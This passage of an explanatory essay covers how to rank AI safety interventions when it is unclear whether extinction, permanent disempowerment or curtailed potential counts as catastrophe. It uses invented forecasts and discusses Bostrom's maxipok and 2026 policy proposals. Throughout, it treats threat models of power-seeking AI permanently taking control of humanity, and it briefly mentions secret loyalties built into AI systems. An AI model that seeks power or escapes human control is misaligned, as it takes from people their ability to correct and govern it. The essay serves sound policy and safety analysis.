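# How to rank AI safety interventions when it is unclear which outcomes count as a catastrophe

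## Three definitions of AI catastrophe and what it means to be unsure between them

An AI safety intervention is anything people do to make advanced artificial intelligence less likely to cause enormous harm. Examples include technical research, licensing laws, treaties between governments, and funds for independent testing. Nobody can pay for all of them, so funders and officials have to rank them, often by how much each one lowers the probability of a catastrophe. This requires a definition of catastrophe, and writers disagree about it. Some count only human extinction. Others also count futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs, or futures that go tolerably well but fall far short of what was possible. An intervention can look excellent under one of these definitions and harmful under another, and the person choosing may not know which definition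 to trust.

### The three definitions

The *extinction definition* counts only the premature extinction of humanity or its intelligent descendants. The *disempowerment definition* also counts any future in which people at large permanently lose control to AI systems or a small group. The *curtailed-potential definition* counts all of these outcomes, plus any future that permanently achieves only a small part of its potential value.

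Suppose that AI systems take over government and industry and then treat people well. Everyone has food, medicine and leisure, but people can never again change anything important. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes roughly this future, in which humanity gets a tiny share of the universe's resources but can still live very well. It presents this as a likely result if present AI development soon leads to machines with human-level general ability. This future is a catastrophe under the disempowerment definition but not under the extinction definition.

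The disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions disagree about a different future, in which people keep control of AI, cure most diseases, and end poverty, but then permanently lock their institutions into a form that rules out nearly everything better. Only the curtailed-potential definition counts this as a catastrophe, because nobody has died early or lost control. The shortfall is easy to overlook, but *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay on improving the long-run future, suggests that the step from today's world to a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from that utopia to the best futures people could feasibly reach.

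| Outcome, if permanent | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies early and no intelligent life succeeds them | catastrophe | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| People live comfortably under the rule of AI systems or a small group | no | catastrophe | catastrophe |
| People keep control but settle for a small part of what was possible | no | no | catastrophe |

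The curtailed-potential definition includes every outcome covered by the disempowerment definition, so it counts even an AI-ruled future that turns out extremely well as a catastrophe. Someone who cared only about total value would not count that future as one.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, judge loss of control by whether people keep a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People hand decisions to machines and institutions all the time, and a society that delegates a great deal has not lost control in this sense if it can take those decisions back. Many separate acts of delegation, each reasonable, could lead to loss of control without a disaster by weakening the institutions through which people would reverse them. The death toll is a poor guide to whether control has been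 lost, because a large, healthy population could be permanently powerless and the survivors of a terrible war might still be able to regain control.

### Greaves's survey of definitions

Philosophers usually call disasters on this scale existential catastrophes. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the ways of defining the term and shows how much depends on details that a quick definition omits.

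She starts with human extinction and finds two faults with it as a definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anybody does, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. The boundary of the species also doesn't matter in itself. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else or was replaced by artificial minds, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors had the intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experience) that made humans special. Nor does it matter where the survivors live, so people thriving on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable would be no catastrophe. But the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the end of life from Earth. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient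 life, which is close to the extinction definition above.

Greaves still finds this too narrow, because people who study these risks worry about other outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a much smaller population at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction.

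Another problem with relying only on extinction is that, on some serious moral views, it would not be very bad. People who hold these views can agree that the deaths would be terrible, but they dispute how bad it would be to lose the future. Totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare in all the lives ever lived in it, easily implies that extinction is enormously bad, because it forfeits the welfare of everyone who would have come later. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and it is hard to say for whom the absence of future people is bad. Greaves says only that it is less clear what such views imply about extinction. People who put reducing suffering far ahead of increasing happiness are also less likely to condemn extinction, since a world without people contains no human suffering. Other critics point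 to what humans do to animals and conclude that an early end to humanity would be a gain even under totalism.

Greaves observes that people with these views may still regard a technologically entrenched dictatorship as a catastrophe. Their views fit badly into the three definitions above, which all count extinction as a catastrophe. Someone who gives such a view real weight is unsure about extinction, the one outcome on which the three definitions agree.

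Greaves's remaining candidates define catastrophe by how much is lost. The simplest counts any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and she measures that value by what immediate, painless extinction would eliminate. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on what happens afterwards. A dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse after ten years, in which case it was not an existential catastrophe. Trivial acts can also qualify. If helping a stranger across the road changes, through some untraceable chain of events, which people are later born, and this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later, then the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but doesn't think it refutes the definition.

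The next candidate replaces actual value with expected value, and it needs two ideas that most methods of ranking need too. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. The *expected value* of a prospect is the average value of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. Take a future with an 80 per cent chance of going well, which is worth 100 units, and a 20 per cent chance of coming to nothing:

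0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

In this example, a worldwide dictatorship then seizes power. Life under it has no value, but there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it and the good future goes ahead. The expected value falls from 80 units to 0.01 × 100 = 1, a loss of nearly 99 per cent. Greaves accepts that "a large fraction" is vague and says that 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be a reasonable reading. On either reading, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if somebody later overthrows the dictatorship.

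The same case, which Greaves calls a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, is a problem for the best-known definitions. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's *potential*. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship leaves it intact, because escape is still possible. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course would also exclude permanent dictatorships, which are frightening largely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it is less confusing to use that term.

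She prefers to define catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. The event must cause the loss, not just reveal it. If a regime's subjects lose hope when they discover that it has secretly been unshakeable for years, the catastrophe happened when the regime took over. The loss must also be permanent, which excludes an odd case in which a sadist creates a vast number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal.

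Greaves's definition overlaps with the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions but matches neither. Under her definition, a dictatorship is a catastrophe because it would make the future so much worse, whereas under the disempowerment definition the loss of control is itself catastrophic, however pleasant the result. A mediocre future that everybody had good reason to expect all along may not meet her definition, because its arrival reduces expected value very little, but it is clearly a case of curtailed potential.

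### Unsure about words, about values or about facts

It is fair to ask whether any of these definitions could be *correct*, given that people may use a word as they like. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, opens with a case that shows how loose ordinary usage is. Austrians called the Kaprun train accident, which killed 155 people, a catastrophe, though few would say the same of a year's road deaths, which come to more than three times as many. He then sets out several technical definitions. One looks at whether an outcome falls below some threshold of desirability, another at whether many deaths are concentrated in one unlikely event, and a third at whether the harm is so sudden and great that it breaks with everything before it. He takes no stand on which is right. He also points out that the threshold makes no difference to somebody who simply maximises expected value. Such a person needs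 to know how good each outcome is and how probable, and labelling some of the outcomes "catastrophic" changes neither. (A rule such as Bostrom's maxipok, which ranks actions by the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, does need a line, but the line has to fall where the value falls.)

Some uncertainty about how to define catastrophe is only about words and doesn't affect decisions. Forethought's *Better Futures* reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value this century and discusses every lesser shortfall under the heading of flourishing. It argues that working on flourishing may offer more room to improve the future than working on survival. A reader who called a mediocre future a catastrophe would be using the word differently but would still agree with the essay about what to do. Polling specialists wouldn't help settle the definition, because respondents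 to surveys on existential risk interpret the key phrases differently.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises another verbal question, which is whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but digital emulations of human minds carry on. Once people agree on what the emulations experience and how much it matters, they only have to decide how to use the word "extinct". Terminology can still do harm by steering attention. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that rough heuristics have become the standard terms and now draw people away from estimating expected value. That is a reason to choose terms carefully, but it doesn't favor any intervention over another.

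Doubt about value, by contrast, can remain even when people agree completely on words and facts. Two people can share the same picture of the comfortable AI-ruled world, down to how long people live and how content they are, yet one thinks self-government matters so much that losing it forever is a disaster, while the other thinks good lives are enough. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that classing disempowerment as existential involves judgements of this sort, about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. For the purpose of ranking, being unsure between the definitions means being unsure which of these people is right. Somebody might have 60 per cent credence that permanent loss of control is a disaster in itself, and 40 per cent that it is not.

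Doubt about facts is easy to mistake for doubt about which definition is right. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for worry into six steps. The first five are forecasts, from people being able to build capable, planning AI systems to such systems permanently disempowering nearly everyone. He estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold, and the five multiply to about 5 per cent by 2070. (A note he added in May 2022 raises his overall estimate of existential catastrophe to more than 10 per cent.) The sixth step, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a value judgement and partly another forecast. As Carlsmith notes, someone could be optimistic about a future under AI control because they expect the systems to be conscious, to feel pleasure, or to share some human aims.

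Two advisers can appear to define catastrophe differently only because they make different factual assumptions. For example, they might consider a future in which AI systems seize control, leave humans in comfort and fill the galaxy with machine minds. The first calls it a catastrophe and the second does not, so they appear to hold the disempowerment and extinction definitions respectively. But the first has assumed that the machines feel nothing, and the second that they flourish. Asking both to assume that the machines lead rich and happy lives would show whether they also disagree about value. If the first then withdraws her objection, they never did, but if she still objects because humans lost their say without agreeing to it, they do.

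Carlsmith would partly agree with her. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems, and he allows that sharing power with conscious and cooperative ones may be right. But he wants people to choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing.

An adviser should separate her doubt about what the machines would be like from her doubt about which definition of catastrophe is right. She can treat rule by flourishing minds and rule by machines that feel nothing as two outcomes, estimate how likely each is, and then judge which of them is a catastrophe. If she instead lowers her credence in the disempowerment definition because the machines might be happy, she is using a forecast to settle a value judgement. If she also allows for happy machines when she estimates the outcomes, she counts the same doubt twice.

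### Sign reversal

Disagreement about value causes the most trouble for a ranking when it changes whether an intervention is worth doing at all. A *sign reversal* occurs when an intervention is better than doing nothing under one definition and worse than doing nothing under another. For example, merging rival AI projects into one could lower the risk that an uncontrolled system kills everyone, by reducing the competitive pressure on developers to neglect safety. But it would also raise the risk of permanent rule by a few, because one group would hold the most powerful AI with no rival to check it.

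*AI centralization and the one ring* is a deliberately one-sided warning about concentrated power, but it grants that scattered development may make high safety standards harder to maintain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines in more detail the case for merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and casts some doubt on the claim that a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Regulation could calm the race without a merger, rivals sometimes compete to be safer, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up, so the risk could rise or fall. The claim that a merger would concentrate power looks firmer. With one project, there would be fewer outside experts able to detect secret loyalties built into its systems, and the limits on its power would depend on policies that a government could drop. Forethought calls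 the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do net harm because of the concentration of power.

The disempowerment definition also counts extinction as a catastrophe, so a measure that lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship is worse than doing nothing under that definition only if it adds more risk than it removes. Other things equal, a measure that cut the chance of extinction by three percentage points and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by one would be better than doing nothing under both definitions. If it raised the chance of dictatorship by five points instead, it would be better than doing nothing only under the extinction definition.

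## Setting out the decision: options, outcomes and scores under each definition

An intervention may reduce the risk of catastrophe under one definition and raise it under another. Whether it does depends on how far it moves the probability of each bad outcome, so an adviser has to forecast those probabilities before she can rank anything. She first lists her options, including doing nothing, and a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Then she estimates the probability of each outcome once for each option. After that, she uses the definitions only to mark which outcomes count as catastrophes.

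Starting from each definition and rating every option under it mixes doubts about facts, which belong in the forecast, with doubts about value.

### Options, a baseline and five outcomes

The *baseline* is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether people who care about the long run should work only on existential risk, describes it as the action of wasting the time or money under one's control. This description is useful because only the decision-maker's own resources are wasted. The baseline still includes what everyone else does, such as AI companies training models and other governments passing laws.

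Suppose that an adviser has to rank three interventions for a government. The first is a central project, which merges the rival efforts to build AGI into one. Another is a long pause in the development of the most capable systems. The last is independent testing, which obliges companies to let outsiders examine their models before release. She sorts the possible futures into five outcomes:

1. Extinction: humanity and any intelligent descendants die out early.
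2. Permanent AI rule: people survive, but AI systems hold power for good.
3. Permanent rule by a few humans: a small group holds power for good.
4. Permanent stagnation: people at large keep control but lock in arrangements that rule out most of what was possible.
5. Open flourishing: people keep control, life goes well, and much better futures remain within reach.

Each possible future has to go into exactly one of these categories, so awkward cases need a rule. A simple rule is to classify each future by how it ends up. If an AI system seizes power and kills everyone ten years later, the outcome is extinction. If a dictatorship collapses after ten years, the outcome is whatever follows it.

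How finely the adviser should divide the outcomes depends partly on the definitions. If a definition counts part of an outcome as a catastrophe but not the rest, she needs to split that outcome. Each of the three definitions used here treats AI rule and rule by a few humans the same way, so she could merge those two without changing any score. She keeps them separate because a central project makes one more likely and the other less likely, and it is easier to forecast each probability than the combined one.

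### From one forecast to three columns of scores

The probabilities below, in per cent, are invented. They are not estimates of anything, and their only purpose is to make the definitions disagree.

| Option | Extinction | Permanent AI rule | Permanent rule by a few | Permanent stagnation | Open flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Central project | 5 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 55 |
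| Long pause | 6 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 55 |
| Independent testing | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 62 |

Each row reflects assumptions about what the option would do. The central project makes the same trade as the merger described earlier. It halves the risk of extinction but more than doubles the risk of permanent rule by a few. The pause gives safety research time to catch up, but the agencies and treaties that enforce it might become permanent, and then the technology needed for a far better future would never arrive. Testing catches a few dangerous models and otherwise changes little.

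A *score* is the number of percentage points by which an option lowers the probability of catastrophe, as one definition counts catastrophe:

score = probability of catastrophe at the baseline − probability of catastrophe with the option

The extinction definition counts only the first outcome, the disempowerment definition counts the first three, and the curtailed-potential definition counts everything except open flourishing. For the long pause, the three calculations are:

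- Extinction: 10 − 6 = +4
- Disempowerment: (10 + 10 + 10) − (6 + 7 + 10) = 30 − 23 = +7
- Curtailed potential: (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) − (6 + 7 + 10 + 22) = 40 − 45 = −5

The same sums for the other options give the full set of scores.

| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Central project | +5 | −5 | −5 |
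| Long pause | +4 | +7 | −5 |
| Independent testing | +1 | +2 | +2 |

Each of the three interventions ranks first under one definition. The central project goes from helping to doing harm once the definition includes loss of control, and the pause does so only when the definition also includes stagnation.

Suppose the adviser had let a different colleague fill in each column. The colleague filling in the disempowerment column trusts the central project's constitution, so he puts permanent rule by a few at 14 per cent instead of 22 and adds the other eight points to open flourishing. His score for the central project is 30 − 27 = +3, compared with −5 in the curtailed-potential column. The difference comes from a disagreement about how well the project would be governed, not from the definitions. Anyone who put his 14 per cent into the shared forecast would get +3 in both columns. In this example,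 any shared forecast gives the central project the same score under both definitions, because the project does not change the probability of stagnation.

Scores do leave something out. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action *x*, compared with the baseline *b*, into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. A score measures only Pₓ − P_b. The paper's example is a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but locks in more authoritarian control and so makes the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a future without that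 government is worth 100 units, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. A 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as curtailed potential, so unless the authoritarian control amounts to disempowerment, the world government scores +1 under all three definitions even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

These columns also leave out harms that don't last. A pause that delayed a cancer drug by twenty years would lead to many deaths, and none of them would be counted. An adviser who cares about such harms, as nearly everyone does, has to record them separately.

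### First checks

Before deciding how much weight each definition deserves, the adviser can rule out any option that scores worse than the same alternative under every definition, because no weighting of these definitions can put it first. This removes the baseline of doing nothing, which independent testing beats by one point under the first definition and by two points under each of the other two. Doing nothing is therefore not the cautious choice, even for someone who has no idea which definition is right. Each remaining option scores highest under one definition, so the check removes nothing else.

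The central project remains a candidate only because it leads the pause by one point under the extinction definition. It ties with the pause under the curtailed-potential definition and trails it by twelve points under the disempowerment definition. If the project's extinction risk were 7 per cent instead of 5, with the two percentage points taken from open flourishing, its scores would be +3, −7 and −7, and the pause would beat it under all three definitions.

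So the adviser also needs to know which of her results would still hold if the forecast changed to numbers that a well-informed colleague might defend. To test this, she has to change the shared forecast rather than an individual score, so that all three columns move together. Each row must still add up to 100.

The central project and the pause each cut the combined risk of extinction and AI rule by seven points. The central project does net good under all three definitions as long as the risk of rule by a few stays below 17 per cent, a rise of less than seven points. The pause does net good under all three as long as the risk of stagnation stays below 17 per cent. In the table below, the probability of open flourishing is adjusted so that each option's probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

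| Changed forecast | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central project, with rule by a few at 15 instead of 22 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Central project, with extinction at 10 instead of 5 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Long pause, with stagnation at 15 instead of 22 | +4 | +7 | +2 |

Neither reversal is very secure. A colleague who expects good safeguards on a central project could defend 15 per cent for rule by a few, and on that forecast the definitions do not conflict. Testing and the central project would tie under two definitions and the central project would lead under the third, so there would be no reason to prefer testing. The second row removes the reversal by assuming that merging the projects does nothing about extinction, which is roughly the doubt that Forethought raised about takeover risk. No definition then favours the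 merger, so the adviser can rule it out.

When a reversal disappears this easily, a week of work on the forecast may be more useful than a week of moral philosophy. The adviser in the example has already done the forecasting work and has kept her original numbers.

### Two proposals from 2026

Real proposals don't come with probabilities, but their supporters and critics usually reveal which outcomes they have in mind. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 resemble the pause and the testing scheme.

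The newer one is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each threshold. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

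Altman and Brockman most want to prevent permanent AI rule, and they don't assume the AI would be hostile. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their warning that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its aims matched theirs perfectly. In the post, they also show some concern about the other outcomes. OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting halt. It also credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which counts against a single central project.

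Critics of the plan mostly doubt that it would do anything. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, reads it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). If he is right, the plan's row in the forecast matches the baseline and it scores zero in every column. Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An adviser can't score the plan until she has supplied those details, and different answers would give her different rows.

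Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has a more specific worry about the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that this one covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. He argues that companies could game a limit based on this measure, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

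Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the gap using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In these models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Slowing progress that much might still be valuable, but an adviser shouldn't forecast that the cap would stop it.

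The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, is much closer to the long pause. Its main provisions, as listed in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place, set prison terms of up to 20 years, and make it policy to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The act's definitions target extinction and permanent AI rule. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system able to plan and execute the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

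The critics expect the ban to cause harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank on technology policy, argues that it would sacrifice medical and scientific progress and give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is more sympathetic to the aim in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But he objects to a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States falls behind and would let authoritarians exploit the rules.

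Neither of them mentions the five outcomes, but their objections can be matched to two. Lost progress corresponds to stagnation, though it counts in the third column only if the loss is permanent. A decisive lead for an authoritarian state corresponds to permanent rule by a few, which the invented forecast for the pause leaves at 10 per cent. If the critics persuaded the adviser to raise that figure to 18 and lower the figure for open flourishing by the same amount, the pause's score would fall from +7 to −1 under the disempowerment definition. The pause would then have an advantage only under the extinction definition, and ITIF disputes that advantage too.

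The scores depend heavily on which version of the bill she is considering, so each version needs its own row. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced development. The ban looks much more likely than the pause to end in stagnation. A ban that China joined would also need a separate row from one that it ignored. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) finds that the text also prohibits any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say current models already have. On that reading, the bill outlaws AI that companies already run. Casar has also spoken of a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI.

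Each row also assumes that the measure goes ahead. In September, Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. If a donor paid for a campaign that raised the chance of a pause by ten percentage points and had no other effects, the campaign's expected scores would be a tenth of the pause's, or +0.4, +0.7 and −0.5.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

Using different baselines in different columns is probably the easiest mistake to make, because people who argue about a policy rarely share one. The sponsors of the Act compare it with a world in which companies build machines that nobody can control. ITIF compares it with a world in which safety research and testing advance alongside the technology. Suppose the adviser took her extinction column from someone who shared the sponsors' view and put the risk of extinction without a pause at 15 per cent.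 The pause would then score +9 in that column and appear to beat the central project comfortably, even though it is a point behind on a common baseline.

Counting an outcome twice is a subtler error. Suppose three of the ten points for extinction at the baseline come from AI systems that first take power and then kill everyone. She could easily enter those three points under permanent AI rule as well. The row would then add up to 103, and the total risk under the disempowerment definition would rise from 30 to 33. If she made this mistake only in the baseline row, every intervention would wrongly gain three points in that column. Adding up each row catches the error, unless she has already lowered the figure for open flourishing to bring the total back to 100.

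Testing can also do harm, though people treat it as harmless and it has no negative score in the example. If a dangerous model passes a test, everyone can end up worse off than with no test, because companies release the model sooner and officials stop worrying. The dispute over perplexity shows how this might happen, because a model could stay under an agreed limit while later training made it far more capable. If false assurance raised the risk of extinction under the testing scheme from 9 per cent to 11, with the two points coming out of open flourishing, the scheme's scores would fall from +1, +2 and +2 to −1, 0 and 0. The adviser would then have to put the baseline back on her list, since no other option beats it under all three definitions.

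## Ranking by the chance of an acceptable outcome: the maxipok rule

An adviser who has scored her options can choose the one most likely to avoid catastrophe and ignore everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this rule *maxipok*, for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome".

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the name maxipok. An okay outcome is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule doesn't rank some okay outcomes above others, so Bostrom calls it a kind of satisficing rule (one that aims for good enough, not for the best). He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of existential disaster to zero, so the worst case is a disaster whatever people do. Bostrom takes maximin to imply that everyone should start partying, since that would be the most enjoyable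 choice if the end were near. Maximin wouldn't help the adviser in the running example either, because each of her options leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

Bostrom describes maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb" rather than a complete theory, because people have moral aims besides preventing disaster. He thinks it helps them set priorities, because projects that feel good attract effort easily, and reducing a risk that isn't yet hurting anybody doesn't feel as good. His 2013 wording also limits the rule to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole.

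The argument behind the rule dates from 2003 and compares safety with speed. If people will one day settle other star systems, each year of delay means that an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximize total welfare, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, so reducing that risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four". By this reasoning, the delay from a twenty-year pause in AI development matters very little, but a permanent pause could close off most of the future.

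### Maxipok in the running example

To apply the rule, the adviser adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that a definition does not count as catastrophes. Her forecast gives these chances of an acceptable outcome, in per cent:

| Option | Extinction definition | Disempowerment definition | Curtailed-potential definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Central project | **95** | 65 | 55 |
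| Long pause | 94 | **77** | 55 |
| Independent testing | 91 | 72 | **62** |

Following maxipok, she would choose the central project under the extinction definition, the pause under the disempowerment definition and testing under the curtailed-potential definition. These options also have the highest scores, because a score is the change from the baseline in the probability of an acceptable outcome. Maxipok therefore gives her a single answer only once she has settled on a definition. She could average the columns, but she would need a credence in each definition, and maxipok doesn't use such credences.

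Bostrom's own definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. If she adopted it, she would still have to interpret "drastic" before she could choose. If she counts permanent stagnation and both kinds of permanent rule as drastic, she would be using the curtailed-potential column again and would choose testing. If she considers stagnation disappointing but not drastic, she would choose the pause.

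Forethought's *Against Maxipok* suggests a stricter reading, in which an outcome is an existential catastrophe only if it makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. Someone who thinks a comfortable life under permanent rulers is far better than no life at all would then no longer count stagnation or either kind of permanent rule as a catastrophe. Only extinction would remain, so the central project would rank first.

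### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Even with a fixed definition, the 2003 argument isn't enough to support maxipok. It shows that safety matters more than speed, but people can affect the long run in other ways. The forum essay *past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" to mean a lasting improvement in the long-term future other than by preventing existential catastrophe. It points out that the huge number of future people doesn't by itself favour work on existential risk, since a smaller improvement in how well all of them live might do more good.

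*Beyond Existential Risk*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, makes a full case against maxipok on this point. In the formula given earlier, it calls the gain from making catastrophe less likely, (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b, the *existential impact*, and the gain from making the surviving futures better, Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b), the *trajectory impact*. Maxipok ranks options by existential impact alone.

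Maxipok therefore favours the world government described earlier, which eliminates a 1 per cent risk of extinction but reduces the future's value by 5 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi call this case Strong World Government.

How large would the risk have to be for the trade to pay? Call it *r*, suppose that the government still removes all of it, and let a surviving future without the government be worth 1. The two parts balance when

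r × 1 − 1 × 0.05 = 0, so r = 0.05

The government is worth having if the risk is above 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, for instance, the total would be +0.03. But someone following maxipok under the extinction definition would accept the government at any risk above zero, even one in a million. They would also accept it if it made the future 40 per cent worse, which would bring the total to −0.39 at the original 1 per cent risk.

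### Dichotomy

Bostrom partly anticipated this in a 2013 reply to a critic. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they spread smoothly between the extremes. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this sharp division *Dichotomy*. It holds that possible futures cluster in two places, one near zero value and one at some very high value, with little in between, and that nothing anyone does can move the future outside these clusters.

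Dichotomy would support maxipok because preventing a catastrophe would gain far more than improving a future that survives. If every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100 and every catastrophe between 0 and 1, improving a surviving future gains at most one unit, while turning a catastrophe into a surviving future gains at least 98. As long as people can shift the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, the best option overall will be very nearly the best at preventing catastrophe. The paper's precise version of maxipok is this claim, limited to the decisions that matter most for the long run. For example, any option that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might also achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

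The long pause shows what happens without Dichotomy. Let open flourishing be worth 100, and extinction and both kinds of permanent rule be worth nothing. Let *s* be the value of permanent stagnation. Compared with the baseline, the pause raises the probability of stagnation by 12 points and lowers the probability of open flourishing by 5, so

change in expected value = 0.12 × s − 5

| Value of stagnation | Long pause | Independent testing |
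|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +2 |
| 10 | −3.8 | +2 |
| 50 | +1 | +2 |
| 100 | +7 | +2 |

The top row reproduces the scores under the curtailed-potential definition, and the bottom row reproduces those under the disempowerment definition. The top scores equal the change in expected value only if stagnation is worth as little as extinction, and the bottom scores only if it is worth as much as open flourishing. The pause becomes better than doing nothing once *s* passes about 42, and better than testing once it passes about 58. An adviser who accepts Dichotomy has to decide which cluster stagnation belongs to, while one who rejects it has to estimate how good a stagnant world would be.

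### Three arguments for Dichotomy

Dichotomy looks doubtful at first. If one person became the permanent dictator of the world, the resulting society could be superb, dreadful or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless take three arguments for Dichotomy seriously.

The first is Bostrom's own suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. On their reading, a society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible would go on to achieve about 90 per cent. The dictator is a problem for this argument too. He might find out what is good and not care, or avoid finding out because he suspects that the knowledge would change his aims.

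There is a more careful version that relies on wealth. Suppose that people get satisfaction both from spending on themselves and from doing good, and that only the satisfaction from spending on themselves tails off. Economists call such preferences quasilinear:

U = f(x) + g(y)

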